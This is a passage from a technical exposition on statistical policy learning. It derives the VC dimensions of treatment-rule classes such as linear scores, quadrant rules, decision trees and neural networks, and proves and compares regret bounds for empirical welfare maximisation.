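In $d$ covariates these rules have $v = d+1$. They can shatter the set containing the origin and the $d$ points that have a 1 for one covariate and 0 for the rest. To treat exactly a given subset of these points, set $\beta_0 = 1/2$ if the subset includes the origin and $-1/2$ if it does not. Then set each $\beta_j$ to $1$ if the subset includes the $j$-th of the other points and $-1$ if it does not. The score is $\beta_0$ at the origin and $\beta_0+\beta_j$ at the $j$-th other point, where it has the same sign as $\beta_j$.

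Linear rules cannot shatter any set of $d+2$ points. Kupavskii (2020), in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes*, calls this essentially equivalent to Radon's theorem, which says that any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. In the plane, either one of the four points lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the four are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. A linear rule that treated one group and not the other would have to separate the two overlapping hulls with a straight boundary, which is impossible.

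Kitagawa and Tetenov also consider generalised scores,

$$\beta_1f_1(x) + \dots + \beta_mf_m(x) \ge g(x),$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and $g$ are known functions, such as squares or products of covariates. They give the dimension as $m+1$, citing a 1999 textbook by Dudley. But linear scores are the special case with $g = 0$ and the $m = d+1$ functions $1, x_1, \dots, x_d$. Their own figure for that case is $d+1$, which is $m$.

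A short argument shows that $m$ is the right bound in general. Take any $m+1$ points, and let $h_i$ be the left side minus the right side of the inequality at $x_i$. The conditions $\sum_i a_if_j(x_i) = 0$, one for each $j$, are $m$ linear equations in $m+1$ unknowns, so they have a solution $a$ that is not all zeros. For every choice of $\beta$,

$$\sum_i a_ih_i = -\sum_i a_i\,g(x_i) = c,$$

and $c$ does not depend on $\beta$. Reverse the signs of $a$ if necessary so that $c \ge 0$ and, if $c = 0$, so that at least one $a_i$ is positive. Now suppose some policy leaves untreated exactly the points with $a_i > 0$. Those points have $h_i < 0$ and the others have $h_i \ge 0$, so no term of the sum is positive, and every term with $a_i > 0$ is negative. The sum therefore cannot equal $c$, and no policy in the class produces this pattern. If the functions $f_j$ are linearly independent, there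 are $m$ points at which the score can take any values at all, so $v$ is exactly $m$.

The extra 1 probably comes from the VC index, which is $m+1$ here. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* and *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) also give linear rules a VC dimension one higher than their number of coefficients. *Data-Driven Policy Learning for Continuous Treatments* (2024) correctly bounds the VC dimension of a similar class by the dimension of the vector space that contains it. The error matters little in an upper bound on regret, which remains true if $v$ is too large. With $m = 3$, it makes the bound 15% looser. A lower bound, however, could be false if $v$ is too large.

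Some rules are generalised scores even though they do not look like scores. Suppose a programme will serve everyone who lives within some distance $r$ of a new clinic, and the planner may choose both $r$ and the clinic's location $c$. The rule $|x-c|^2 \le r^2$ rearranges to

$$2c_1x_1 + 2c_2x_2 + (r^2-|c|^2) \ge |x|^2,$$

which has three coefficients, so $v \le 3$. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) notes that balls shatter every set that half-spaces shatter, which makes $v$ exactly 3. Flexible scores cost more. One that includes all squares and products of ten covariates has 66 coefficients and $v = 66$, against 11 for the linear score.

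### Quadrant rules

Kitagawa and Tetenov study a job-training experiment using quadrant rules, a class that is easier to explain to applicants. A quadrant rule sets one cut-off for years of schooling and one for earnings before the programme, and treats people who are on the required side of both. The data determine the cut-offs and the sides, so the rule may favour people with more or less schooling, and with higher or lower earnings.

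These rules shatter three points. For example, three applicants might have 10, 12 and 14 years of schooling and earnings of \$5,000, \$15,000 and \$5,000 respectively. A schooling cut-off can treat the first applicant alone, the third alone, the first two or the last two. An earnings cut-off can treat the second applicant alone or the other two. Cut-offs beyond the range of the data treat everyone or no one, which completes the eight subsets.

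Quadrant rules cannot shatter four points. If they could, then for each point some quadrant would contain the other three but not that one. The excluded point would fail at least one of the two cut-offs that the other three pass, so it would lie strictly further left, right, up or down than all of them. Only one point can be strictly furthest in each direction, so each of the four would be furthest in a different one. We can call them left, right, top and bottom.

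Suppose a quadrant rule treats both top and bottom. Left and right lie between them in height, so they also pass the rule's cut-off on height. To leave left and right untreated, the horizontal cut-off would have to exclude both, but it excludes people on one side only. If it excludes left, then right passes, because right is further over than top and bottom. Likewise, left passes if the cut-off excludes right. No quadrant rule therefore treats only top and bottom, so $v = 3$.

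Linear rules in two covariates also have $v = 3$, so the regret bound is the same for both classes although the policies look different. Fixing the direction of each cut-off in advance, for instance to "at most this much schooling and at most these earnings", lowers the dimension to 2. Allowing an upper and a lower cut-off on each covariate raises it to 4. It can't be higher because any such rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of five points also contains the fifth.

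### Unions, intersections and merged classes

Many programmes have several eligibility conditions and admit people who meet all of them (an intersection) or at least one (a union). Swapping the treated and the untreated does not change which sets a policy class shatters, so results for intersections carry over to unions.

Suppose a policy treats only people who pass all $k$ rules, each from a class of VC dimension $v$. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, each class can pick out at most $(en/v)^v$ subsets of $n$ points. The $k$ subsets together determine who is treated, so the combined class can pick out at most $(en/v)^{kv}$ subsets. Shattering $n$ points requires $2^n$ subsets, which is more than $(en/v)^{kv}$ once $n$ reaches $2kv\log_2(3k)$, so the combined class has VC dimension below that number. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* attributes this bound on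 the dimension to a 1989 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth.

The bound can be very loose. A quadrant rule is the intersection of two one-covariate cut-offs, each from a class with $v = 2$, so the same count gives a dimension of at most 20, while the true value is 3. Unions of $k$ intervals, such as a programme for people aged 18 to 25 or 50 to 65, have dimension exactly $2k$, as *Answer or Abstain* (2026) records. Given $2k$ points on a line, any subset forms at most $k$ unbroken runs, so $k$ intervals can cover it. With $2k+1$ points, treating every other point, starting with the first, requires $k+1$ intervals.

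Whether the factor $\log k$ is necessary depends on the class. *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (2025) reports that it disappears when $v = 1$, where the union of $k$ rules has dimension at most $k$. For intersections of $k$ linear rules in $d$ covariates, *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018) showed that the dimension is of order $dk\log k$, at least for $d \ge 4$. Researchers had long assumed that it was of order $dk$, according to *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020). The difference hardly matters for a programme with two or three scores.

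An analyst might also find the best quadrant rule and the best linear rule and keep whichever has the higher estimated welfare. This amounts to EWM over the two classes merged into one. Merging classes of dimensions $v_1$ and $v_2$ gives a dimension of at most $v_1+v_2+1$, here 7. On $n = v_1+v_2+2$ points, the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows the merged class at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{v_1}\binom ni + \sum_{i=0}^{v_2}\binom ni = \sum_{i=0}^{v_1}\binom ni + \sum_{i=v_1+2}^{n}\binom ni$$

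subsets. The right-hand side omits the term for $i = v_1+1$, so it is less than $2^n$.

### Decision trees

A decision tree splits people into two groups by a cut-off on one covariate, then splits each group by another cut-off, and so on. Everyone in the same final group, or leaf, gets the same treatment. A tree of depth $L$ has up to $2^L-1$ cut-offs and $2^L$ leaves.

With $L = 1$, the data choose one covariate, a cut-off and a direction. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, found the exact dimension for $p$ continuous covariates. It is the largest $s$ with

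$$\binom{s}{\lfloor s/2\rfloor} \le 2p.$$

The left side counts the subsets that contain half the points, rounded down, and shattering requires a rule for each of them. Each covariate puts the points in one order, so a cut-off on it can pick out only two subsets of a given size, one from each end. So $p$ covariates can pick out at most $2p$ subsets of that size. Leboeuf and colleagues proved that some arrangement of points attains this limit.

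The formula gives $s = 3$ for two covariates. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan mention in a footnote that one- and two-covariate threshold rules have the same dimension in this case, but not when there are more covariates to choose from. For ten covariates $s$ is 6, and for a thousand it is 13. Choosing the single most useful of a thousand covariates therefore adds much less complexity than weighting all of them, which gives $v = 1{,}001$.

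For deeper trees, Athey and Wager bound the covering number directly. Take any finite set of points. For each covariate, keep just enough cut-offs that any other cut-off disagrees with one of them on at most a share $\varepsilon/(L2^L)$ of the points. This takes a number of cut-offs proportional to $pL2^L/\varepsilon$. A leaf consists of the people who meet $L$ conditions, so moving every condition to the nearest cut-off on the list changes the leaf's membership by at most a share $\varepsilon/2^L$ of the points. Over $2^L$ leaves, the changes affect at most a share $\varepsilon$. Every tree is therefore within Hamming distance $\varepsilon$ of one built from the list. Counting the ways to choose $2^L-1$ cut-offs from the list and a treatment for each leaf, then taking logarithms, gives a bound of order

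$$2^L\log(1/\varepsilon) + 2^L\log p + L2^L.$$

Leboeuf and colleagues bound the VC dimension itself, at order $2^L(L+\log p)$ for a tree with $2^L$ leaves. Papers on policy learning usually either quote $2^L\log p$, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* does, or use notation that omits logarithmic factors, as Fan and colleagues do. The bound $2^L\log p$ is fine for shallow trees with many covariates, but it fails with a single covariate. In that case $\log p$ is zero, but a tree of depth $L$ can split the line into $2^L$ pieces and label each one independently, so its VC dimension is $2^L$.

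Adding a level to decision trees raises the bound on their VC dimension $v$ more than adding covariates does, even many of them. On $n$ points, $p$ covariates allow at most $pn$ different cuts, so depth-2 trees produce at most $16(pn)^3$ treatment patterns. With $p = 10$, this is less than $2^n$ for all $n \ge 29$, so $v \le 28$. The same count gives upper bounds of 39 for depth-2 trees on 100 covariates and 74 for depth-3 trees on 10.

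Some evidence suggests that these bounds track real overfitting. Leboeuf and colleagues used theirs to decide which branches of a fitted tree to remove. On 25 classification data sets, this worked better than two standard pruning methods, one of which relies on cross-validation. The test did not involve treatment choice, where the labels are much noisier.

### Neural networks

A policy can also treat the people for whom a neural network's output is positive. In a ReLU network, a common type, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative values with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with $W$ weights in $L$ layers has VC dimension at most of order $WL\log W$. They also constructed networks with VC dimension of order $WL\log(W/L)$,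 so the upper bound is close to the best possible.

A neural network's VC dimension can far exceed its number of weights. Suppose 100,000 people are arranged in 1,000 rows and 100 columns, with row and column as covariates. For each row, the network stores one weight whose binary digits list the desired treatments for the 100 people in it. The first layer selects the weight for a person's row, and later layers extract the digit for the person's column. The digits can encode any assignment of treatments, so the network shatters all 100,000 points. By Bartlett and colleagues' formula, 4,202 weights are enough.

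The worst-case guarantee has to cover networks that store treatments in the hundredth binary digit of a weight. A fitted network is unlikely to do this, so the VC dimension may greatly overstate how much a trained network overfits. Even a small network with ten covariates and one hidden layer of 20 units has 241 weights, and the explicit version of the upper bound gives a VC dimension of about 4,900. The linear score in the same covariates has VC dimension 11. Since regret bounds grow with $\sqrt v$, the network's bound is about 21 times as large as the linear score's.

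### Randomised policies

Some policies assign each person a probability of treatment. The logistic policy

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}, \qquad s(x) = \beta_1f_1(x)+\dots+\beta_mf_m(x),$$

treats people with high scores almost always and people with low scores almost never. It takes values between 0 and 1, so it does not correspond to a single treated set, and the dimension that matters is that of the subgraphs of the policies themselves.

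For a height $t$ strictly between 0 and 1, the policy reaches $t$ at $x$ exactly when

$$s(x) \ge \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is a generalised score in the variables $x$ and $t$, with a known function on the right, so its dimension is at most $m$. Points with other heights lie in every subgraph or in none, so they cannot belong to a shattered set. Randomising in this way therefore adds no complexity to the linear rule "treat if $s(x) \ge 0$". *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* reaches the same conclusion from a textbook theorem on increasing transformations, though again with $m+1$ in place of $m$. The transfer lemma does not apply here, but the general rule for multiplying by a fixed function gives the welfare functions a dimension of at most $2m$, so the rate is unchanged.

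### Classes with infinite dimension

With a continuous covariate, the class of all measurable policies has infinite dimension, because every finite set of points is measurable.

With two covariates, the class of policies with a convex treated region has infinite VC dimension, even though convexity rules out holes and scattered patches. Convex sets shatter any finite set of points on a circle, because the convex hull of each subset contains none of the other points. Limiting the number of corners makes the dimension finite. A convex polygon with $k$ corners is the intersection of $k$ half-planes, so the class of such polygons has VC dimension at most $6k\log_2(3k)$. In $d$ dimensions, Kupavskii proved a bound of $8d^2k\log_2k$ for polytopes with at most $k$ vertices.

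Monotone boundaries matter more, because a policymaker could easily want one. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan consider a scholarship whose required grade average rises with parental income. The treated set is $\{x_2 \ge f(x_1)\}$, where $x_1$ is income, $x_2$ is the grade average and $f$ may be any increasing function.

This class shatters sets of every size, for the same reason that the subgraphs of non-decreasing functions do. Suppose ten students have incomes from \$10,000 to \$100,000 in steps of \$10,000 and, in the same order, grade averages from 2.1 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. A policy can admit any subset of them by setting the requirement at each student's income equal to that student's grade average if the student is in the subset, and 0.05 higher if not. The requirement still rises with income, and straight lines between these ten points complete the function.

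If a policy class has infinite VC dimension, no guarantee holds in every population, but learning is still possible with further assumptions. For monotone rules, *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) uses bracketing entropy, a different measure of complexity. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan replace the boundary with one made of $T$ straight pieces, and *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) does the same.

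### Adding constraints

Adding a requirement to a policy class cannot raise its VC dimension, because the original class shatters every set that the restricted class shatters. Athey and Wager note that this covers budget limits and restrictions on treatment rates within subgroups. Checking a budget limit exactly requires knowing the population distribution of covariates. When planners do not know it, Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that they ration places at random if a policy makes too many people eligible, and show that regret still shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

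Adding a constraint does not always lower the VC dimension either. The piecewise-linear boundaries have $T+1$ coefficients, which are their heights at the $T+1$ incomes where pieces begin or end, so $v = T+1$, although Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan give $T+2$. Requiring the boundary to rise leaves $v$ unchanged, because the scholarship construction still works with one student at each of these incomes.

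In the table, "derived above" marks values that follow from the arguments in this section.

| Policy class | VC dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy, covariates with $K$ possible values | $K$ | Kitagawa and Tetenov |
| Cut-off on one covariate, either direction | 2 | Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan |
| Union of $k$ intervals | $2k$ | *Answer or Abstain* |
| Linear score in $d$ covariates | $d+1$ | Kitagawa and Tetenov |
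| Score with $m$ linearly independent known functions | $m$ | derived above; Kitagawa and Tetenov give $m+1$ |
| Within a chosen distance of a chosen place in the plane | 3 | derived above |
| Quadrant rules in two covariates, all directions | 3 | derived above |
| One cut-off on the best of $p$ covariates | largest $s$ with $\binom{s}{\lfloor s/2\rfloor} \le 2p$ | Leboeuf and colleagues |
| Unions or intersections of $k$ rules of dimension $v$ | below $2kv\log_2(3k)$ | *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* |
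| Trees of depth $L$ in $p$ covariates | at most of order $2^L(L+\log p)$ | Leboeuf and colleagues |
| ReLU networks, $W$ weights and $L$ layers | at most of order $WL\log W$ | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Logistic policies with $m$ linearly independent functions | $m$ (subgraphs) | derived above; *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* gives $m+1$ |
| Rising boundary with $T$ straight pieces | $T+1$ | derived above; Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan give $T+2$ |
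| Any rising boundary in two continuous covariates | infinite | Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan |
| Convex sets in the plane | infinite | derived above |
| All measurable sets, continuous covariate | infinite | derived above |

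## Proving the upper bound

Every class with a finite entry in that table comes with the same guarantee. Suppose that the analyst knows the propensity score, and that the data meet the three assumptions: unconfoundedness, outcomes in an interval of length $M$, and overlap with constant $\kappa$. Theorem 2.1 of Kitagawa and Tetenov then states that, for every sample size $n$,

$$\sup_{P}\Big\{W^*_\Pi - E_P\big[W(\hat\pi)\big]\Big\} \;\le\; C_1\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}.$$

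The supremum runs over all populations $P$ that meet the assumptions with these values of $M$ and $\kappa$. $C_1$ is a universal constant, so it does not depend on the class, population or sample size.

The proof closely follows one that Gábor Lugosi gave for classification in 2002. A short version fits on a page but leaves an unwanted factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$, which a longer version removes. Both versions start with the same two steps.

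### From regret to estimation error

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in $\Pi$, or one as close to the best as desired if no policy attains the maximum. Adding and subtracting estimated welfare gives

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi) = \big[W(\pi^*)-\widehat W(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\widehat W(\pi^*)-\widehat W(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\widehat W(\hat\pi)-W(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because EWM chose $\hat\pi$ to maximise $\widehat W$. Each of the other two is an error in estimating the welfare of one policy in $\Pi$, so neither can exceed the largest such error. Therefore

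$$W^*_\Pi - W(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)\big|.$$

*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses the same three bracketed terms, and its welfare estimate weights people by when they entered the experiment.

The inequality lets us study the whole class of policies instead of $\hat\pi$, which depends on the data in a complicated way. For a policy fixed in advance, $\widehat W(\pi)$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with the right mean, so its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. That argument fails for $\hat\pi$, because EWM picks it partly because its estimate is high by chance. In the six-person example with no treatment effect, the best threshold rule had an average estimated gain of 0.40 and a true gain of zero. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis,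 1971) starts from the same difficulty. By Bernoulli's theorem, the relative frequency of one event converges to its probability, but many applications require estimating the probabilities of a whole class of events from one sample.

The factor 2 is wasteful if the aim is to bound expected regret. The best policy $\pi^*$ depends on the population and not on the sample, so the first bracket averages to zero over samples. That leaves

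$$W^*_\Pi - E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; E\Big[\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big(\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

which halves every bound that follows. The published proof keeps the 2, and so do the steps below until the constants come up for comparison.

### Random signs

The next step deals with $W(\pi)$, which depends on the unknown population. $Z_i$ denotes person $i$'s outcome, treatment status and covariates, and $f_\pi$ is the function from the transfer lemma. Estimated welfare is the sample average of $f_\pi(Z_i)$, and $W(\pi)$ is the population mean of $f_\pi$. By the lemma, the functions $f_\pi$ form a VC-subgraph class of dimension at most $v$, with envelope $\bar F = M/(2\kappa)$.

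Now imagine a second sample $Z_1',\dots,Z_n'$ from the same population, independent of the first. Nobody has to collect it. It enters because its average of $f_\pi$ has expectation $W(\pi)$, so it can stand in for the population:

$$E\sup_{\pi}\big|\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)\big| \;\le\; E\sup_\pi\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_\pi(Z_i)-f_\pi(Z_i')\big)\Big|.$$

This step uses Jensen's inequality. The left side averages over the second sample before taking the supremum, and taking the supremum first cannot make the result smaller.

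The two people $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ are exchangeable. Swapping them reverses the sign of the $i$-th difference and leaves the joint distribution unchanged. So flip a fair coin for each pair and swap or not accordingly, which multiplies the $i$-th difference by a random sign $\sigma_i = \pm1$. The expectation stays the same. Separating the two samples then gives two terms with equal expectations, and hence

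$$E\sup_{\pi}\big|\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)\big| \;\le\; 2\,E\sup_\pi\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f_\pi(Z_i)\Big|.$$

This step is called symmetrisation. The expectation on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how strongly some member of the class can correlate with pure noise.

The threshold rules illustrate what this quantity measures. If we ignore outcomes and add up the random signs of the people each policy treats, the best threshold rule for six people reaches an average total of 1.53, or 0.26 per person in the sample. The unrestricted rule treats exactly the people with a plus sign and averages 0.5 per person. With 600 people, the average for the best threshold rule falls to 0.03, while the unrestricted rule's stays at 0.5. The spurious gains in the first section followed the same pattern because, when training has no effect, the coin flips that assign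 people to it act as the random signs.

After symmetrisation, the quantity to be bounded no longer involves population welfare. Conditional on the data, only the signs are random. Two policies that treat the same members of the sample give the same signed sum, so even an infinite policy class reduces to a finite set of vectors.

### The short proof

The tool for a finite list is a lemma of Pascal Massart. Let $A$ be a finite set of vectors in $n$ dimensions, each of Euclidean length at most $r$. Then

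$$E\max_{a\in A}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i a_i \;\le\; r\sqrt{2\ln|A|}.$$

The lecture notes of Dekel and Kapila (2011), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theory*, contain a proof of a few lines. For any $s > 0$, Jensen's inequality moves the exponential inside the expectation, and the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum:

$$\exp\Big(s\,E\max_{a}\sum_i\sigma_ia_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_{a\in A}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{sa_i}+e^{-sa_i}}{2} \;\le\; \sum_{a\in A}\prod_{i=1}^n e^{s^2a_i^2/2} \;\le\; |A|\,e^{s^2r^2/2}.$$

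The product appears because the signs are independent, and the second inequality follows from comparing the power series of $(e^x+e^{-x})/2$ and $e^{x^2/2}$ term by term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ bounds the expected maximum by $\ln|A|/s + sr^2/2$. Setting $s = \sqrt{2\ln|A|}/r$ makes this bound $r\sqrt{2\ln|A|}$.

The signs enter only through the inequality $E e^{sX} \le e^{s^2r^2/2}$ for each sum $X$. Variables with this property are called sub-Gaussian because their exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal variable with variance $r^2$. The maximum of many such variables grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of their number, so the regret bound shrinks to zero as the sample grows if the number of policies is polynomial in the sample size, but not if it is exponential.

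For EWM, each vector is $(f_\pi(Z_1),\dots,f_\pi(Z_n))$. Its entries are at most $\bar F$ in absolute value, so its length is at most $\bar F\sqrt n$. The vector depends on the policy only through which of the $n$ people it treats, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most $S = (en/v)^v$ possibilities when $n \ge v$. Handling the absolute value means adding the negative of each vector to the list, which makes $2S$. Putting the steps together,

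$$W^*_\Pi - E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; 2\cdot2\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac{M}{2\kappa}\sqrt n\,\sqrt{2\ln(2S)} \;=\; \frac{2M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2S)}{n}}.$$

One factor of 2 comes from the regret inequality and the other from symmetrisation.

This is already a complete guarantee. It needs neither covering numbers nor the transfer lemma. Without the avoidable factor 2 the absolute values go too, and the bound becomes

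$$W^*_\Pi - E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \frac M\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(en/v)}{n}}.$$

The argument's only defect is the extra logarithm in the rate, which appears because the lemma accounts for the number and length of the vectors but not for how close together they are.

### Chaining

Chaining corrects this by approximating each policy in stages, from coarse to fine. The fine stages require many more distinctions than the coarse ones, but each fine distinction changes the sum very little.

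We hold the data fixed and measure the distance between two vectors by the root mean square difference of their entries. We start with the zero vector, which is within $\bar F$ of every vector in the class. For $k = 1, 2, \dots$, let $B_k$ be a cover of the class with radius $2^{-k}\bar F$ that contains as few vectors as possible, and let $N_k$ be the number of vectors in $B_k$.

Let $f^*$ be the vector in the class with the largest $|\sum_i\sigma_if_i|$, and let $f^{(k)}$ be the member of $B_k$ closest to it, with $f^{(0)} = 0$. The sample allows only finitely many vectors, so $f^{(k)}$ equals $f^*$ once $k$ is large enough. Everything in between cancels in the telescoping sum

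$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if^*_i = \sum_{k\ge1}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(f^{(k)}_i-f^{(k-1)}_i\big).$$

Consider one link of the chain, from $f^{(k-1)}$ to $f^{(k)}$. Both ends are close to $f^*$, so the triangle inequality bounds the distance between them by $2^{-(k-1)}\bar F + 2^{-k}\bar F = 3\cdot2^{-k}\bar F$. There are at most $N_{k-1}N_k \le N_k^2$ possible links at stage $k$. Massart's lemma, applied to the links and their negatives, bounds the expected contribution of stage $k$ by

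$$3\cdot2^{-k}\bar F\sqrt n\,\sqrt{2\ln(2N_k^2)} \;=\; 6\cdot2^{-k}\bar F\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\ln(\sqrt2\,N_k)}.$$

It remains to add up the stages. Writing $N(\varepsilon\bar F)$ for the covering number at radius $\varepsilon\bar F$, which falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, the sum is at most

$$12\,\bar F\sqrt n\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln\big(\sqrt2\,N(\varepsilon\bar F)\big)}\;d\varepsilon.$$

This is called an entropy integral because the logarithm of a covering number is also known as metric entropy. The integral could diverge, since covering numbers go to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. It converges when the VC dimension is finite, because the covering bound for VC-subgraph classes ensures that $\ln N(\varepsilon\bar F)$ grows no faster than $2v\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and the square root of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ has a finite integral down to zero. If the logarithm of the covering number grew like $1/\varepsilon^2$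 instead, the integrand would behave like $1/\varepsilon$, so the integral would diverge and this argument would give no finite bound.

The integral is therefore at most a constant times $\sqrt v$, and the sum is at most $C'\bar F\sqrt{nv}$ for a universal constant $C'$. Symmetrisation multiplies this bound by $2/n$, and the regret inequality multiplies it by another 2. Since $\bar F = M/(2\kappa)$, this gives Theorem 2.1 with $C_1 = 2C'$.

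The logarithm of $n$ disappears because the covering bound does not depend on $n$. A larger sample lets the class produce more patterns, but the new patterns lie close to old ones, and they enter the sum at late stages with tiny weights. Most of the sum comes from the start of the chain. For example, the first three covers contribute about 85% when $v = 1$ and the unspecified constant in Kitagawa and Tetenov's covering bound is set to 1.

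### How large the constant is

The published proof defines the constant by

$$C_1 = 24\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln(\sqrt2K)+\ln2+2\ln(16e)-2\ln\varepsilon}\;\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $K$ is the universal constant in van der Vaart and Wellner's covering bound. The textbook theorem does not give a value for $K$, so strictly speaking the theorem has no numerical content until someone supplies one. With $K = 1$, the terms that do not involve $\varepsilon$ add up to 8.585, the integral is 3.24, and $C_1$ is about 78. The choice matters less than one might fear, since $K$ sits inside a logarithm under a square root. With $K = 100$, $C_1$ would be about 93.

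Haussler's bound lets us avoid $K$. For a given person, $f_\pi$ equals the weighted outcome if the policy assigns the treatment status the person actually had, and zero otherwise. So if two policies disagree on a share $h$ of the sample, their vectors are at most $\bar F\sqrt h$ apart. A cover of the policies at Hamming radius $\varepsilon^2$ is therefore a cover of the functions at radius $\varepsilon\bar F$, and it needs at most $e(v+1)(2e/\varepsilon^2)^v$ balls.

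The integral can also stop at 1/2 instead of 1, because the first cover has radius $\bar F/2$. Delatte (2022), in *Maximal inequalities*, notes that similarly tightening the upper limit reduces the constant in a bound on Rademacher complexity from 31 to 19. With both changes, the chaining argument above proves Theorem 2.1 with $C_1 = 32$.

Other published inequalities do better or worse. Baraud bounds the largest estimation error for a wider family of classes, which includes the VC-major ones, and the result works out to a constant of 44.7 here. The sharpest comes from *Robust estimation of a regression function in exponential families* (2020). Its proof also uses chaining, but each cover has a radius about 54 times smaller than the last, so the chain has far fewer links. As stated, its theorem implies a regret bound of

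$$\frac M\kappa\left(14.3\sqrt{\frac vn}+820\,\frac vn\right).$$

The second term comes from a step that adapts the bound to functions with small variance. Bounding the variance by its largest possible value makes that step unnecessary, and the same proof then gives a bound of $14.3\,(M/\kappa)\sqrt{v/n}$ at every sample size.

The table lists the number that multiplies $(M/\kappa)\sqrt{v/n}$ in each bound. For the short proof this number grows slowly with $n$, so the table gives its value for $v = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$.

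| Proof | With the factor 2 in the regret inequality | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa and Tetenov, with $K = 1$ | 78 | 39 |
| Baraud | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Kitagawa and Tetenov's chaining, with Haussler's bound and upper limit 1/2 | 32 | 16 |
| *Robust estimation of a regression function in exponential families*, variance step omitted | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| Short proof, $v = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$ | 7.2 | 3.5 |

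The short proof gives the smallest bound at this sample size despite having the worst rate, because its logarithm increases the bound far less than the constants from chaining do. Even the sharpest chaining bound in the table becomes smaller than the short proof's bound only when $n/v$ exceeds about 47 billion, which for $v = 5$ means more than 200 billion people. With the published constant and $K = 1$, $n/v$ would have to exceed roughly $10^{328}$.

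These differences determine whether the theorem gives a useful bound for a given study. Regret cannot exceed $M$, so a bound above $M$ is uninformative. In an experiment that assigns treatment by a fair coin, with $v = 5$, the published bound drops below $M$ at about 121,000 people, while the short bound without the factor 2 drops below it at 185. The short bound is therefore the better choice for a numerical guarantee. Chaining is needed to establish the exact rate, so that the upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant.

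The factor $1/\kappa$ is also larger than it has to be. A weighted outcome as big as $M/(2\kappa)$ can occur only for someone whose treatment status had probability $\kappa$, so it is rare. Let $s_i$ be person $i$'s outcome divided by the probability of the treatment status they had. No policy's vector is longer than $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$, and

$$E\big[s_i^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{4}\,E\!\left[\frac1{e(X)}+\frac1{1-e(X)}\right] = \frac{M^2}{4}\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{e(X)\,(1-e(X))}\right] \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{4\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

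Using this length in Massart's lemma replaces $M/\kappa$ by $M/\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}$ in the short bound. The two are equal at $\kappa = 1/2$, but at $\kappa = 0.05$ the first is $20M$ and the second is $4.6M$. The same replacement works in the chaining proof, because Haussler's bound still holds when the Hamming distance weights some people more than others. The variance step in *Robust estimation of a regression function in exponential families* leads to a similar improvement, but introduces the extra term in $v/n$.

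### A bound for nearly every sample

Theorem 2.1 bounds the average regret over samples, so regret can still be very large in a few of them. From a bound on the mean alone, Markov's inequality shows only that regret exceeds twenty times the bound in at most 5% of samples. McDiarmid's inequality gives a much better guarantee. If a quantity computed from $n$ independent observations changes by at most $c$ when any one observation changes, then it exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/(nc^2))$.

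The largest estimation error, $\sup_\pi|\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)|$, is a quantity of this kind. Replacing one person changes one of the $n$ terms in each $\widehat W(\pi)$, and that term always lies between $-M/(2\kappa)$ and $M/(2\kappa)$. So $c = M/(\kappa n)$. Setting the probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives $t = (M/\kappa)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. By the regret inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

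$$W^*_\Pi - W(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac M\kappa\left(C_1\sqrt{\frac vn}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

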